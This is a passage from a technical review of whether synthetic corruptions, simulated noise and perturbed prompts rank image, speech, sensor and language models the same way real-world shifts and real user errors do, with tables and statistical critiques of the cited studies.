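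Both results can therefore be right. In a mixed set of models, those that lose little accuracy under varied corruptions also tend to lose little under natural shifts. On ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet, most of this correlation disappears after controlling for clean accuracy. But neither study reports how well a ranking by accuracy under corruption matches a ranking by accuracy under natural shift, which is the comparison a buyer would use.

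### Rankings by accuracy

In *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues (2020) tested 39 models on ImageNet-C and several natural test sets, using 23 measures of robustness in all. The measures ranked the models in much the same order, but they also followed clean accuracy closely, so clean accuracy could explain the agreement.

To check whether the measures had anything else in common, they predicted each one from clean accuracy with a straight line, then looked for patterns shared by the residuals, the parts the line did not explain. Only one pattern was stronger than in randomly shuffled data, so the tests seem to share roughly one trait beyond clean accuracy. This is a little more encouraging than a correlation of 0.24, perhaps because many of the 39 models were trained on large amounts of extra data, which can help under several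 shifts at once.

Djolonga and colleagues also measured how much each test helps identify which of 12 families a model belongs to. Tests based on altered ImageNet pictures provided very little information beyond clean accuracy, while ObjectNet and the video frames provided somewhat more. This is only indirect evidence about noise tests, because a test could be poor at identifying a model's family and still good at predicting its accuracy in use.

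In one of their experiments, enlarging the test images often raised accuracy on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A considerably, and required only extra computation. It rarely helped on ImageNet-C, whose images are already cropped to 224 pixels a side, so enlarging them adds no detail. A buyer who relied on ImageNet-C would miss this improvement and might reject a model that needed only larger inputs.

### Synthetic and real blur

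Synthetic robustness is more likely to predict natural robustness when the corruption resembles the natural shift. Hendrycks and colleagues collected 1,000 blurred photographs from 100 ImageNet classes by searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". They tested a ResNet-152 and nine versions of ResNet-50 on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs.

| Model | Clean error | Synthetic blur error | Real blur error |
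|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 65 | 58.7 |
| with more pretraining data | 22.4 | 59 | 54.8 |
| with self-attention | 22.4 | 62 | 56.5 |
| with adversarial training | 46.2 | 74 | 71.6 |
| with speckle noise | 24.2 | 62 | 56.9 |
| with style transfer | 25.4 | 61 | 56.7 |
| with AugMix | 22.5 | 54 | 54.4 |
| with DeepAugment | 23.3 | 55 | 54.2 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 24.2 | 45 | 51.7 |
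| ResNet-152 | 21.7 | 58 | 54.3 |

Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the synthetic blurs track real blur, since both put the models in a similar order. The next table uses their figures to compare synthetic blur with other predictors. It gives Spearman's correlation between several rankings of the ten models and their rankings on two natural test sets.

| Ranking by | Real blur | ImageNet-R |
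|---|---|---|
| Synthetic blur | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| All 15 ImageNet-C corruptions | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Synthetic Gaussian noise | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.47 | 0.04 |

Every synthetic test here predicts natural robustness better than clean accuracy does, and the test that imitates the real problem predicts it best. If the buyer expects blur, synthetic blur is a much better predictor than Gaussian noise.

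Nine of the ten models have clean errors between 21.7 and 25.4 per cent, and this narrow range favours the synthetic tests in the comparison. Clean accuracy would look like a better predictor across a wider range of models. The exact order of the models is also uncertain. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the models in second to fifth place on real blur are within 0.6 points of each other. The seven-point gap between the ordinary ResNet-50 and the version with both augmentations is much less likely to be due to chance.

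Error on synthetic blur predicts how models rank on real blur far better than it predicts the size of an improvement. DeepAugment and AugMix together cut error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur, about a third as much. The larger ResNet-152 has lower error than ResNet-50 by 7 points on synthetic blur and 4.4 on real blur, well over half as much. Augmentation may help more on the synthetic test because the altered training images happen to resemble the synthetic blurs, as Mintun and colleagues found for overlaid copies of a picture.

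### Shifts that corruptions do not resemble

Hendrycks and colleagues present their results as evidence against an earlier version of Taori and colleagues' study. In the final version, Taori and colleagues added ImageNet-R to their comparison. The correlation between effective robustness to corruptions and effective robustness on ImageNet-R was 0.35 across all the non-standard models, and 0.76 among models with robustness treatments other than adversarial training, the category that includes most of the augmentation methods. Taori and colleagues also confirmed that DeepAugment with AugMix helps on ImageNet-R, where the ResNet-50 has an effective robustness of 10.2 points, but found that DeepAugment gives none on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

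The two groups therefore largely agree on the facts. Corruptions and renditions both disturb the fine texture of an image, so a model that depends less on texture can do better on both. ImageNetV2 contains ordinary photographs with their texture intact, so depending less on texture helps little there.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found natural shifts on which augmentation barely helped. They trained classifiers to recognise types of business from Street View photographs of shops in the United States, Mexico and Canada, then tested them on shops in France. The error rate roughly doubled for all five training methods. The methods' ranking on ImageNet-C had a Spearman correlation of 0 with their ranking on the French shops, while their ranking by accuracy on shops in the original three countries had a correlation of 0.9. For eight methods tested on clothing photographs with changes in size,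 viewpoint, zoom and occlusion, the corresponding correlations were 0.43 and 0.97.

These comparisons rank training methods rather than fixed models, because each data set required training new networks. They still give a buyer reason not to choose a method based on its ImageNet-C score when the expected shift is a new country or camera angle. French shopfronts, for example, differ from those elsewhere in architecture and design, and adding blur or grain to images doesn't reproduce those differences.

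### Newer models

These studies mostly tested classifiers from 2020 or earlier, and only 30 of the models in Taori and colleagues' collection were trained on substantially more data than ImageNet. Many later image models are trained on web-scale data that already include such corruptions, so the older correlations may not apply to them.

In 2022, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues studied 66 ImageNet models, half of them a newer kind that blends two versions of CLIP, one as originally trained and one fine-tuned on ImageNet. For these blends, clean accuracy predicted accuracy under shift poorly. Measures of how easily a model's answer changes when the coarse and fine patterns in an image are altered predicted it much better. But no single measure was consistently best across all the models and shifts in the study, so the advantage may be specific to CLIP.

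*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), a small comparison of vision transformers, again found that the order of training methods on natural shifts did not hold on ImageNet-C. A fine-tuned network classified 75.5 per cent of the corrupted images correctly and one trained from scratch 72.2 per cent, while three distilled networks, trained to imitate another network, scored between 70.7 and 71.2 per cent. The first two figures come from single training runs, so the order is tentative. Training length also had a larger effect than the choice of method. One of the distilled networks scored 64.5 per cent about halfway through its training and 70.7 per cent at the end.

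## Does simulated noise work better when it imitates a known physical cause?

On ImageNet, synthetic blur predicted how models would rank on real blurred photographs better than Gaussian noise did. Testers in other fields also often know what will disturb the input, such as fog in front of a car's camera, room echoes in a microphone recording, or drift in a pressure gauge. They can imitate that disturbance, and researchers have compared several such imitations with recordings of the real disturbance.

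### Driving in bad weather

A segmentation model labels every pixel of an image as a category such as road, car or pedestrian. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, which contains street photographs taken in ordinary weather in 50 cities in and around Germany. The synthetic test applied the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions to the Cityscapes validation images at severity 3, because severity 1 has too little effect and severity 5 has too much. The natural test used ACDC, which contains street photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness. The paper lists 26 models for Cityscapes, from the U-Net of 2015 to the InternImage models of 2023.

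Their main score is mean intersection over union. For each class, it divides the number of pixels that both the model and the correct answer assign to that class by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. It then averages the results over the classes.

| Synthetic test | Real condition | Pearson correlation | Pairs of models in the same order, per cent (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 corruptions | All of ACDC | 0.759 | 77 |
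| Snow | Snow | 0.867 | 83 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 | 74 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 | 61 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 | 59 |

The last column is not from the study. It assumes that the two sets of scores are jointly normal, so Kendall's τ is (2/π)·arcsin r and the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Guessing would put 50 per cent of pairs in the right order.

Synthetic snow does well even though, as Agnihotri and colleagues remark, it looks different from real snow to a human. The poor result for brightness is less surprising, because the direction of a shift matters as much as its size. ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes a picture lighter, while night makes it darker and adds headlights and glare.

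ImageNet-C's synthetic fog fails to imitate real fog because it ignores distance, so it can hide a near car as much as a far one. Real fog hides distant objects more. In the usual physical model, an object at distance z keeps a fraction exp(−βz) of its contrast, where β is the density of the fog. If β is 0.02 per metre, a car 10 metres away keeps 82 per cent of its contrast and a car 100 metres away keeps 14 per cent.

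This can't explain why frost better predicts performance in real fog, because frost doesn't vary with distance either. The frost corruption lays a partly transparent picture of ice over the photograph, and Agnihotri and colleagues hypothesise that this affects models in a moderately similar way to real fog. Frost may instead simply separate strong models from weak ones, in which case it would predict performance in rain or darkness just as well. Comparing frost with every ACDC condition would help decide between these explanations, but the study compares it only with fog. The difference may also be partly due to chance. If the 26 models were independent, the 95 per cent interval would run from 0.40 to 0.84 for frost and from −0.04 to 0.65 for synthetic fog.

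### Are the corruptions a reliable proxy?

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the correlation of 0.759 that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real conditions, and that researchers need not photograph bad weather. They acknowledge that some individual corruptions fail as proxies, but their conclusion is too strong even for the average across corruptions, because they did not control for performance on clean images.

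A partial correlation would do this. Let s be the synthetic score, n the score in natural conditions and c the score on clean images. The correlation between s and n that remains after accounting for c is

(r_sn − r_sc·r_nc) / √[(1 − r_sc²)(1 − r_nc²)].

If clean performance correlated at 0.6 with both scores, the 0.759 would fall to 0.62. At 0.8 it would fall to 0.33, and at 0.87 to almost zero. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same research group, found some correlation between clean performance and performance under the worst corruption on another data set, ADE20K. So clean performance probably explains part of the agreement between Cityscapes and ACDC, but the published correlations aren't enough to tell how much.

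A correlation between scores also doesn't show that the best models keep their order. Twenty-six models make 325 pairs, and by the estimate in the table, about 73 of them, mostly pairs with similar scores, would swap order between the synthetic test and ACDC. The models span eight years of progress, which raises the correlation because almost any test will separate a U-Net from an InternImage. The result supports using corruptions to discard weak models before a road test, but gives much less support for using them to choose between the top two.

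### Echoes in a room

Speech researchers can get closer to a controlled comparison because the same person can read the same sentence twice. In *Realistic multi-microphone data simulation for distant speech recognition* (2017), Ravanelli, Svaizer and Omologo had four speakers read 272 newspaper sentences in the living room of an apartment fitted with microphones, as part of the DIRHA project. The speakers then read the same sentences in a quiet recording studio.

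To turn the studio speech into simulated living-room speech, the researchers measured the room's impulse response for every position and orientation of the speakers. An impulse response is what a microphone would pick up from a single sharp click, including all the echoes. If x is the studio recording, h the impulse response and n the background noise, the simulated recording is

y(t) = (x ∗ h)(t) + n(t),

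where ∗ stands for convolution, which replaces each instant of the speech with a scaled copy of the click and its echoes and adds up all the copies.

They ran six speech recognisers of increasing complexity on both versions. The table gives word error rates, the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Beamforming combines several microphones to favour sound from the speaker's direction.

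| Recogniser | One microphone, real | One microphone, simulated | Beamforming, real | Beamforming, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mono | 62.2 | 64.7 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
| Tri1 | 39.8 | 41.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| Tri2 | 33.0 | 33.6 | 28.4 | 29.1 |
| Tri3 | 21.5 | 22.3 | 18.0 | 19.1 |
| Tri4 | 19.9 | 21.4 | 17.5 | 17.4 |
| Neural network | 12.0 | 13.2 | 10.7 | 11.6 |

The ranking is identical on real and simulated speech (τ = 1). It is also identical in a third set-up, in which the researchers picked the best of five microphones for each sentence. With one microphone, error rates on real and simulated speech differ by only 0.6 to 2.5 points, partly because people read a sentence slightly differently the second time.

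This is the best match between simulation and reality in any of these fields, but the ranking was easy to get right because each recogniser builds on the one before and most of the gaps are large. The only close pair, Tri3 and Tri4, keeps its order, but with beamforming the gap is 0.5 points on real speech and 1.7 on simulated speech. Ravanelli and colleagues give a clean error rate only for the neural network, so we can't tell from their results whether the simulation ranks recognisers better than clean speech does.

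The simulation also took a lot of work, since someone had to carry a loudspeaker around the apartment and measure the responses. An easier method calculates them from the size of the room, treating it as an empty box. With calculated responses, the neural network's error rate was 15.3 per cent, compared with 13.2 for measured responses and 12.0 for real speech.

More accurate physical simulation narrows this gap. In *Room-acoustic simulations as an alternative to measurements for audio-algorithm evaluation*, Götz, Nielsen and colleagues (2025) compared three simulators with 72 responses measured in two rooms. One simulator solves the wave equation, so it reproduces how sound bends around furniture, while the other two treat sound as rays travelling in straight lines. They ran three audio algorithms, two for removing echoes and one for estimating a speaker's distance, and correlated each algorithm's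 scores on the simulated responses with its scores on the measured ones.

| Simulator | Range of correlations with measured results |
|---|---|
| Wave equation | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| Rays, detailed model of the loudspeaker | 0.57 to 0.77 |
| Rays, approximate model of the loudspeaker | 0.10 to 0.56 |

These correlations are computed across positions in a room, so they show that the wave simulator can predict which positions are hard for an algorithm, but not that it can predict which algorithm is better. The simulators also differ in how they model walls and loudspeakers, so the wave equation may not be the only reason the wave simulator did better. All the researchers work for Treble Technologies, which sells the wave simulator.

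*FFASR*, a later benchmark from the same company, does compare models. Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026) recorded new speech from 15 people in an echo-free chamber and placed it in simulated rooms. To check the simulation, they compared 44 responses measured in one office laboratory with simulated versions of the same responses. The laboratory had bare walls, furniture, or absorbing panels on the walls. Across the 15 leading speech recognisers, the average word error rate was 29.0 per cent with the measured responses and 27.7 per cent with the simulated ones.

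Saini and colleagues don't report whether the recognisers kept their order, but their figures allow an estimate. The standard deviation across recognisers is 6.7 points for measured responses, 6.9 for simulated ones and 1.2 for the difference between them. For any two quantities, the variance of the difference is the sum of their variances minus twice their covariance, so

r = (6.7² + 6.9² − 1.2²) / (2 × 6.7 × 6.9) ≈ 0.98.

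The two rankings must therefore be very similar. This is more useful than it would be in a set of widely differing models, because the 15 recognisers perform almost equally on clean speech, with error rates between 3.8 and 5.4 per cent. In simulated rooms with loud noise, their error rates range from 28 to 57 per cent.

But the agreement is weaker evidence than the DIRHA recordings. In both versions of the office test, a computer combined the same chamber speech with a room response, and nobody spoke in the office. The test therefore checks the simulated echoes but not how people talk across a room. Saini and colleagues describe the remaining difference as roughly zero on average, but their 95 per cent interval, from 0.7 to 1.9 points, excludes zero, so the simulated office was slightly too easy. The difference also varied between recognisers, which could change their ranking. It was about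 a point for robust systems and as much as 12.7 points for brittle ones.

### Buses, cafés and streets

Background noise outdoors is harder to imitate than the echoes of a furnished room. For the simulated CHiME-3 speech, the organisers used noise recorded on location and matched the loudness and microphones to their live recordings. In one respect, the simulation is as close to its physical cause as it can be, because the noise is real.

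Even so, the order of the systems can change. *Dereverberation of Autoregressive Envelopes for Far-field Speech Recognition* (2021) gives word error rates on CHiME-3 for eight recognisers that differ in their acoustic features (standard or an alternative called FDLP) and in how they remove echoes.

| System | Live recordings, test set | Simulated, test set | Live recordings, development set |
|---|---|---|---|
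| Standard features | 14.0 | 9.7 | 7.8 |
| with spectral mapping | 14.3 | 12.3 | 8.0 |
| with context-aware echo removal | 13.4 | 13.3 | 7.7 |
| with neural echo removal | 12.9 | 9.8 | 7.2 |
| FDLP features | 12.0 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| with neural echo removal | 13.0 | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| with neural echo removal and regularisation | 11.8 | 9.8 | 6.9 |
| with all of these and joint training | 11.7 | 9.3 | 7.0 |

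The last system is best on both the simulated and live test sets, so the simulation correctly identified the best system. It predicts the order of the other systems poorly. Spearman's correlation between the full simulated and live rankings is only 0.46, and 9 of the 27 untied pairs are in opposite orders. Switching from standard to FDLP features cuts the error by 2 points on live speech but raises it slightly on simulated speech. Context-aware echo removal helps a little on live speech but adds 3.6 points to the error on simulated speech.

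Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the live and simulated rankings, because each is stable across the development and test sets. The development set contains other speakers, recorded on other buses and in other cafés, but the systems rank in almost the same order on its live recordings as on the live test recordings, with a correlation of 0.95. The correlation between the rankings on the two simulated sets is 0.92. For these eight systems, live recordings of different people predicted the ranking on the live test recordings much better than simulations of the same test sentences did.

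Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017), in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, studied the same data and reached a more favourable conclusion. They found that most algorithms perform consistently on real and simulated speech. The one clear exception was minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamforming, which estimates where the speaker is, preserves sound from that direction and suppresses other sound as much as possible.

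The organisers' simulation method may explain why. Barker and colleagues describe a simulator that represents a moving speaker by the direct sound from the mouth to each microphone. An MVDR beamformer that relies on the speaker's position makes much the same simplification. In a real café, the sound also bounces off the table, and microphones sometimes fail. If a simulation and a model are built on the same assumption, the model gets an advantage in the test that it won't have in use. Testers should therefore find out which assumptions about the disturbance are built into each model, and be wary of simulations that share them.

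### Matched noise against white noise

None of these comparisons includes generic noise, so they can't show how much the imitation adds. Speech Robust Bench, by Shah and colleagues, allows that comparison for nine English speech recognisers. It includes white noise, the audio counterpart of independent Gaussian noise on pixels, as well as clean speech mixed with recorded everyday sounds and clean speech with added echoes and room responses. Its natural test is a set of distant-microphone recordings of real dinner parties and meetings.

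The next table uses the published averages to rank the nine recognisers on each test, and gives Spearman's correlation between each ranking and the one on the distant recordings. Every ranking except the clean one is based on how much the error rises above its level on clean speech. The last column covers only the five recognisers that did best on the distant recordings.

| Ranking by | All nine | Best five |
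|---|---|---|
| Everyday noise | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Echoes and room responses | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| White noise | 0.71 | −0.70 |
| Word error rate on clean speech | 0.42 | −0.97 |

Across all nine models, white noise looks like a tolerable substitute for real recordings, mainly because four older or smaller models do badly on everything. Among the five that a buyer would consider, it nearly reverses the order found on the real recordings. White noise ranks one of Nvidia's Parakeet models first and OpenAI's large Whisper model third, while on recordings of real gatherings that Whisper model comes first and that Parakeet model fifth. Everyday noise and simulated rooms rank the two Whisper models in the top two, as the real recordings do.

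The comparison covers only five models, and measuring the rise in error makes models that start with more errors look better, which probably exaggerates the negative figure for clean speech. The clean speech and the gatherings also differ in their speakers and texts. Still, this is some of the clearest evidence that ranking models under noise with a realistic cause works better than ranking them under generic noise. Here it also works much better than ranking them on clean speech.

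A recent result seems to support the same point, but it concerns training rather than testing. Patel, Behera and Sharma (2026), in *NOPE-HYPE*, further trained two speech translation models on 50 hours of English speech with Hindi translations, adding a different kind of noise in each run. Whisper's word error rate was 57.2 per cent after training on clean speech, 62.7 with Gaussian noise, 55.6 with noise from 12 real environments and 55.5 with a detailed simulation of such environments. The researchers call Gaussian noise a weak proxy for real environments. Their experiment shows that it is a poor choice for training, but doesn't settle whether it ranks fixed models badly.

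### Failing sensors

*Reliable Virtual Sensing* (Brandt, Puetz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on what engineers know about how sensors fail. A virtual sensor is a model that estimates something hard to measure from the readings of existing sensors, such as a tyre's temperature from the car's speed and steering. The benchmark covers nine data sets, including air quality, battery charge, heart rate and racing cars.

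Brandt and colleagues first rescale each sensor's readings to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. They then apply one of ten faults to one sensor at a time, at 20 severities from 0.05 to 1. At full severity, a constant bias adds 3 to every rescaled reading, and Gaussian noise has a standard deviation of 3.

The study compared six types of model, plus three versions of one of them, a transformer called TST, that were trained to withstand faults. Gradient-boosted trees usually had the lowest error when averaged over all faults, severities and sensors. These models add up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Two of them, XGBoost and CatBoost, had average ranks of 2.3 and 2.6 among the nine models. ModernTCN, a convolutional network, had the best average rank on clean data (2.2), but its error roughly doubled under faults, the largest relative increase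 of any model.

The top-ranked model also depends on the task. On heart rate, ModernTCN is so accurate without faults that it still has the lowest error with them, at 5.3 beats per minute compared with 9.7 for the runner-up. On tyre temperature, it comes last, with an error of 11.4 degrees compared with 4.4 for XGBoost.

The benchmark also reports errors for each fault separately, so it can be used to test how well generic noise substitutes for a particular fault. In the table, x_t is the reading at time t in a window of T readings. The last two columns give Spearman's correlation of the nine models' ranking under each fault with their ranking under Gaussian noise and with their ranking on clean data. All rankings are based on errors averaged over the data sets.

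| Fault | Faulty reading | Best model | Agreement with Gaussian noise | Agreement with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong scale | x_t·(1 + 2s) | CatBoost | 0.88 | 0.43 |
| Outliers | Random spikes of up to ±3 | ModernTCN | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Clipping | x_t, cut off at ±3(1 − s) | ModernTCN | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| Steady drift | x_t + 3s·t/(T − 1) | TST-F2F | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| Constant bias | x_t + 3s | TST-F2F | 0.45 | 0.15 |
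| Stuck sensor | 3s | TST-F2F | 0.45 | 0.17 |

Gaussian noise gives a better ranking than clean data for four of the six faults, though only slightly for drift. The clean ranking is better for outliers and clipping, perhaps because these faults leave many readings unchanged. Gaussian noise is least informative about bias, which shifts every reading in the window in the same direction, and stuck sensors, which replace every reading.

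An engineer who expects bias would also pick the wrong model by testing with Gaussian noise. xLSTM-Mixer, a recurrent network, ranks first under noise but fourth under bias, while TST-F2F ranks first under bias but seventh under noise. TST-F2F may do well under bias partly because it was first trained to reconstruct readings that had been blanked out, shifted by a constant or covered in noise.

The ranking also depends on how the rest of the system responds to a fault. TST-ISensD was trained with randomly chosen sensors switched off. When a monitor detects a failed sensor and replaces its readings with their average from the training data, this model loses the least accuracy on all nine data sets, and its error rises by only about 3 per cent. But it has the highest error of the nine models under undetected Gaussian noise. Someone who simulated the broken sensor but left out the monitor would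 therefore reject the model best suited to the whole system.

Brandt and colleagues took their faults from published classifications that link types of fault to the physical ways sensors fail, but they did not compare their simulated faults with recorded ones. This gives the shapes of the faults a physical basis, but not their sizes, which are limited to 3 standard deviations by a rule of thumb for spotting anomalies. The limit is the same for a battery's voltage as for a racing car's steering, and Brandt and colleagues note that they have not tested whether another limit would change the rankings. Real failures may also hit several sensors at once, for example when a shared power supply fails, and the benchmark does not yet include such cases.

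An operator with logs of past failures could check the simulation if a separate instrument recorded the true values during those failures. The operator would run the candidate models on the logs and see whether they rank as they do under the simulated fault. Until someone does this, the benchmark can show that the choice of fault changes the ranking, but not which simulated ranking matches real failures.

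## Do perturbed prompts rank language models as real users' errors would?

Language models also receive faulty input, because people mistype words, drop spaces and dictate unfinished sentences. A tester can easily add similar errors to any set of written questions, but the models may rank differently on those errors than on real users' errors.

### Noise in a prompt

Letters are discrete, so a tester can't add a little Gaussian noise to one. Testers usually alter the words or the text around them instead. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tests eight language models using 15 perturbations in four groups. The examples in the table are invented.

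| Group | Perturbations | "How many legs does a spider have?" becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Word changes | Typos, split words, merged words, deleted common words, two kinds of extra spacing | How mnay legs do es a spider have? |
| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end | """""How many legs does a spider have?""""" |
| Added context | A persona, an emotional phrase, an explanatory paraphrase | You are a biologist. How many legs does a spider have? |
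| Paraphrase | New words, new sentence structure, free rewording | What number of legs does a spider have? |

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One wrong letter can replace a familiar token with several rare ones, so a typo that people barely notice may change the model's input considerably.

As in any noise test, an altered question must keep the same right answer. A typo that turns 14 into 41 can change the answer, so Romanou and colleagues keep typos out of equations. They also had GPT-5 check 2,400 questions altered by typos, split words, merged words or deletions, the four riskiest kinds of change. It found five that had lost information needed for the answer. Deleting "of" or "to", for instance, can make the relation between two quantities unclear. Three experts checked a smaller sample, and their judgements matched GPT-5's 94 per cent of the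 time.

An error can be unrealistic even if it doesn't change the correct answer. By default, *Brittlebench* gives every word a 50 per cent chance of a typo, which is surely a higher rate than in most people's messages.

### What Brittlebench measured

Romanou and colleagues tested two commercial models from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The open-weight models are Qwen3 with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice (MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA). The other two are GSM8K, which requires worked arithmetic, and HumanEval, which requires computer code.

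On the multiple-choice questions, the most harmful word change lowered each model's accuracy by an average of 6.5 to 9.4 points. Paraphrases lowered the open-weight models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points and sometimes raised it. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, may have made the questions easier by standardising their language.

They then split the variation in each model's results into two parts. Let p_i be the share of versions of question i that the model answers correctly. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then over all questions and versions

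Var(Y) = Var(p_i) + average of p_i(1 − p_i).

The first term, item difficulty, is large when the model always gets some questions right and always gets others wrong. The second, prompt sensitivity, is large when the model's answer depends on how the question appears. Suppose a model gets one question right in every version and another in half of them. Its total variance is 0.1875, of which 0.0625 is item difficulty and 0.125 is prompt sensitivity. The "brittleness score" is prompt sensitivity's share of the total, here 67 per cent.

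Prompt sensitivity accounted for roughly half of the variance for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. It accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA, while item difficulty dominated on the other four multiple-choice benchmarks.

The brittleness score is a poor basis for choosing a model, because it is a share and doesn't reflect how often the model fails. A model that fails on one version in ten of every question is 90 per cent accurate, but its brittleness is 100 per cent, since no question is harder for it than any other. A model that gets every version of half the questions right and every version of the other half wrong has a brittleness of zero but is only 50 per cent accurate.

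### How much of the reordering is chance?

A single perturbation changed the order of the six open-weight models in 63 per cent of cases. Romanou and colleagues also report the Spearman correlation between the clean and perturbed rankings, averaged over tasks.

| Perturbation | No worked examples in the prompt | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Split words | 0.88 | 0.97 |
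| Typos | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Quotation marks at each end | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Line breaks at each end | 0.63 | 0.74 |

With six models, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.94, so values near 0.9 mean one or two such swaps. If one model falls three places, the coefficient drops to 0.66, close to the results for quotation marks and line breaks.

The 63 per cent would be easier to interpret if Romanou and colleagues had also reported the same figure for clean prompts run twice. They ran each condition once, so random differences between runs also count as effects of the perturbation. They acknowledge that this makes their estimate of prompt sensitivity an upper bound.

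Hu, Segura and colleagues (2026) measured this random variation in *Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* for five open-weight models, including Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they scored the same clean questions twice, 7.5 per cent of the answers flipped, even though the models always chose the most likely next token. The researchers attribute the flips to how the computer batches and adds up numbers. For a model with 75 per cent accuracy, flips at this rate would contribute a fifth of the total variance, even with no change to the prompt.

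If the *Brittlebench* models flipped at the same rate, with gains as likely as losses, the change in the gap between two models from one run to the next would have a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.075/n), where n is the number of questions. That is 1.7 points for 500 questions and 0.3 for 14,000, about the size of MMLU. Averaged over the multiple-choice benchmarks, the three closest pairs of neighbours are 1.7, 2.8 and 3.0 points apart on clean prompts. With these gaps and 500 questions, a rerun would change the order about a quarter of the time, and with gaps half as large, more than half the time. With 14,000 questions, a rerun would almost never change the order in either case.

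Chance could therefore explain many of the changes on small benchmarks, but few on large ones. The results for spaced punctuation also suggest that some of the reordering is noise. This perturbation changed the average accuracy of five of the six models by no more than 0.25 points, yet it changed the models' order on some benchmarks.

Averaging over the six multiple-choice benchmarks removes much of the noise. The table gives average accuracy without worked examples.

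| Model | Clean | Typos | Split words | Line breaks | Quotation marks | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 74.0 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 70.0 | 78.0 | 76.9 | 62.0 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 66.4 | 74.1 | 76.1 | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 66.7 | 59.8 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 57.6 | 62.1 | 56.6 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
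| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 34.2 | 37.2 | 40.2 | 21.9 | 46.7 |

On these averages, nine of the 15 perturbations, including all six word changes, leave the order unchanged. Even line breaks, which changed the rankings on individual benchmarks most, don't change the average ranking. The other six perturbations each swap one pair of adjacent models. Four of these are rewordings that put Llama 3.1 70B one to two points ahead of Llama 3.3 70B.

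Wrapping prompts in quotation marks has a much larger effect. It moves Qwen3 8B from 2.8 points ahead of Qwen3 4B to 6.5 points behind, a change too large to be due to chance. This matters to developers whose software adds quotation marks around prompts. But the perturbations that most resemble users' slips did not change the average order, so for these six models a typo test would have added nothing to the clean ranking.

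Some of the lost accuracy may also come from the answer format, because the scoring program accepts only a letter inside a special tag. With worked examples and quotation marks, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.7 per cent, well below the 20 to 25 per cent expected from guessing among four or five options, so it probably often failed to give its answer in the required form.

Tasks with written answers can give different rankings. On GSM8K, Qwen3 32B led Llama 3.3 70B by 65.1 to 53.8 per cent on clean prompts but trailed it by 20.5 to 49.2 per cent with padding. On HumanEval, word changes reduced both models to below 2 per cent because they copied the broken spelling into their code, such as "numbe r" for "number". Both scores are so low that the test can barely separate the models.

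### Misspellings from Wikipedia

In *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025) used Wikipedia's edit histories as a source of real errors. They collected pairs of removed and added words that differed by one letter, then replaced correct words in test sentences with the misspelt versions. As in Belinkov and Bisk's translation tests, the errors are real but were inserted into clean text.

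Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues tested nine models, from 0.2 to 13 billion parameters, after further training on each task. The models lost an average of 2.3 to 4.3 points of accuracy across tasks and languages. The study doesn't compare how the models rank under real and synthetic errors. Two of the three tasks used errors from Wikipedia and the third used simulated keyboard errors, so no task used both.

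In their results, real misspellings lowered accuracy by 5 to 11 points on an English task that asks whether one sentence follows from another. All nine models ranked the same as they had on clean text (τ = 1), so the clean scores were enough to rank them under real misspellings.

Alavi, Yeltay and colleagues (2025) used the same collection of misspellings alongside synthetic noise in *More Agents Improve Math Problem Solving but Adversarial Robustness Gap Persists*. They gave six open-weight models questions from four mathematics benchmarks and recorded 25 answers to each. For the synthetic noise, they inserted random punctuation marks equal in number to 10, 30 or 50 per cent of the question's length. They also added keyboard typos to words that matter to the question.

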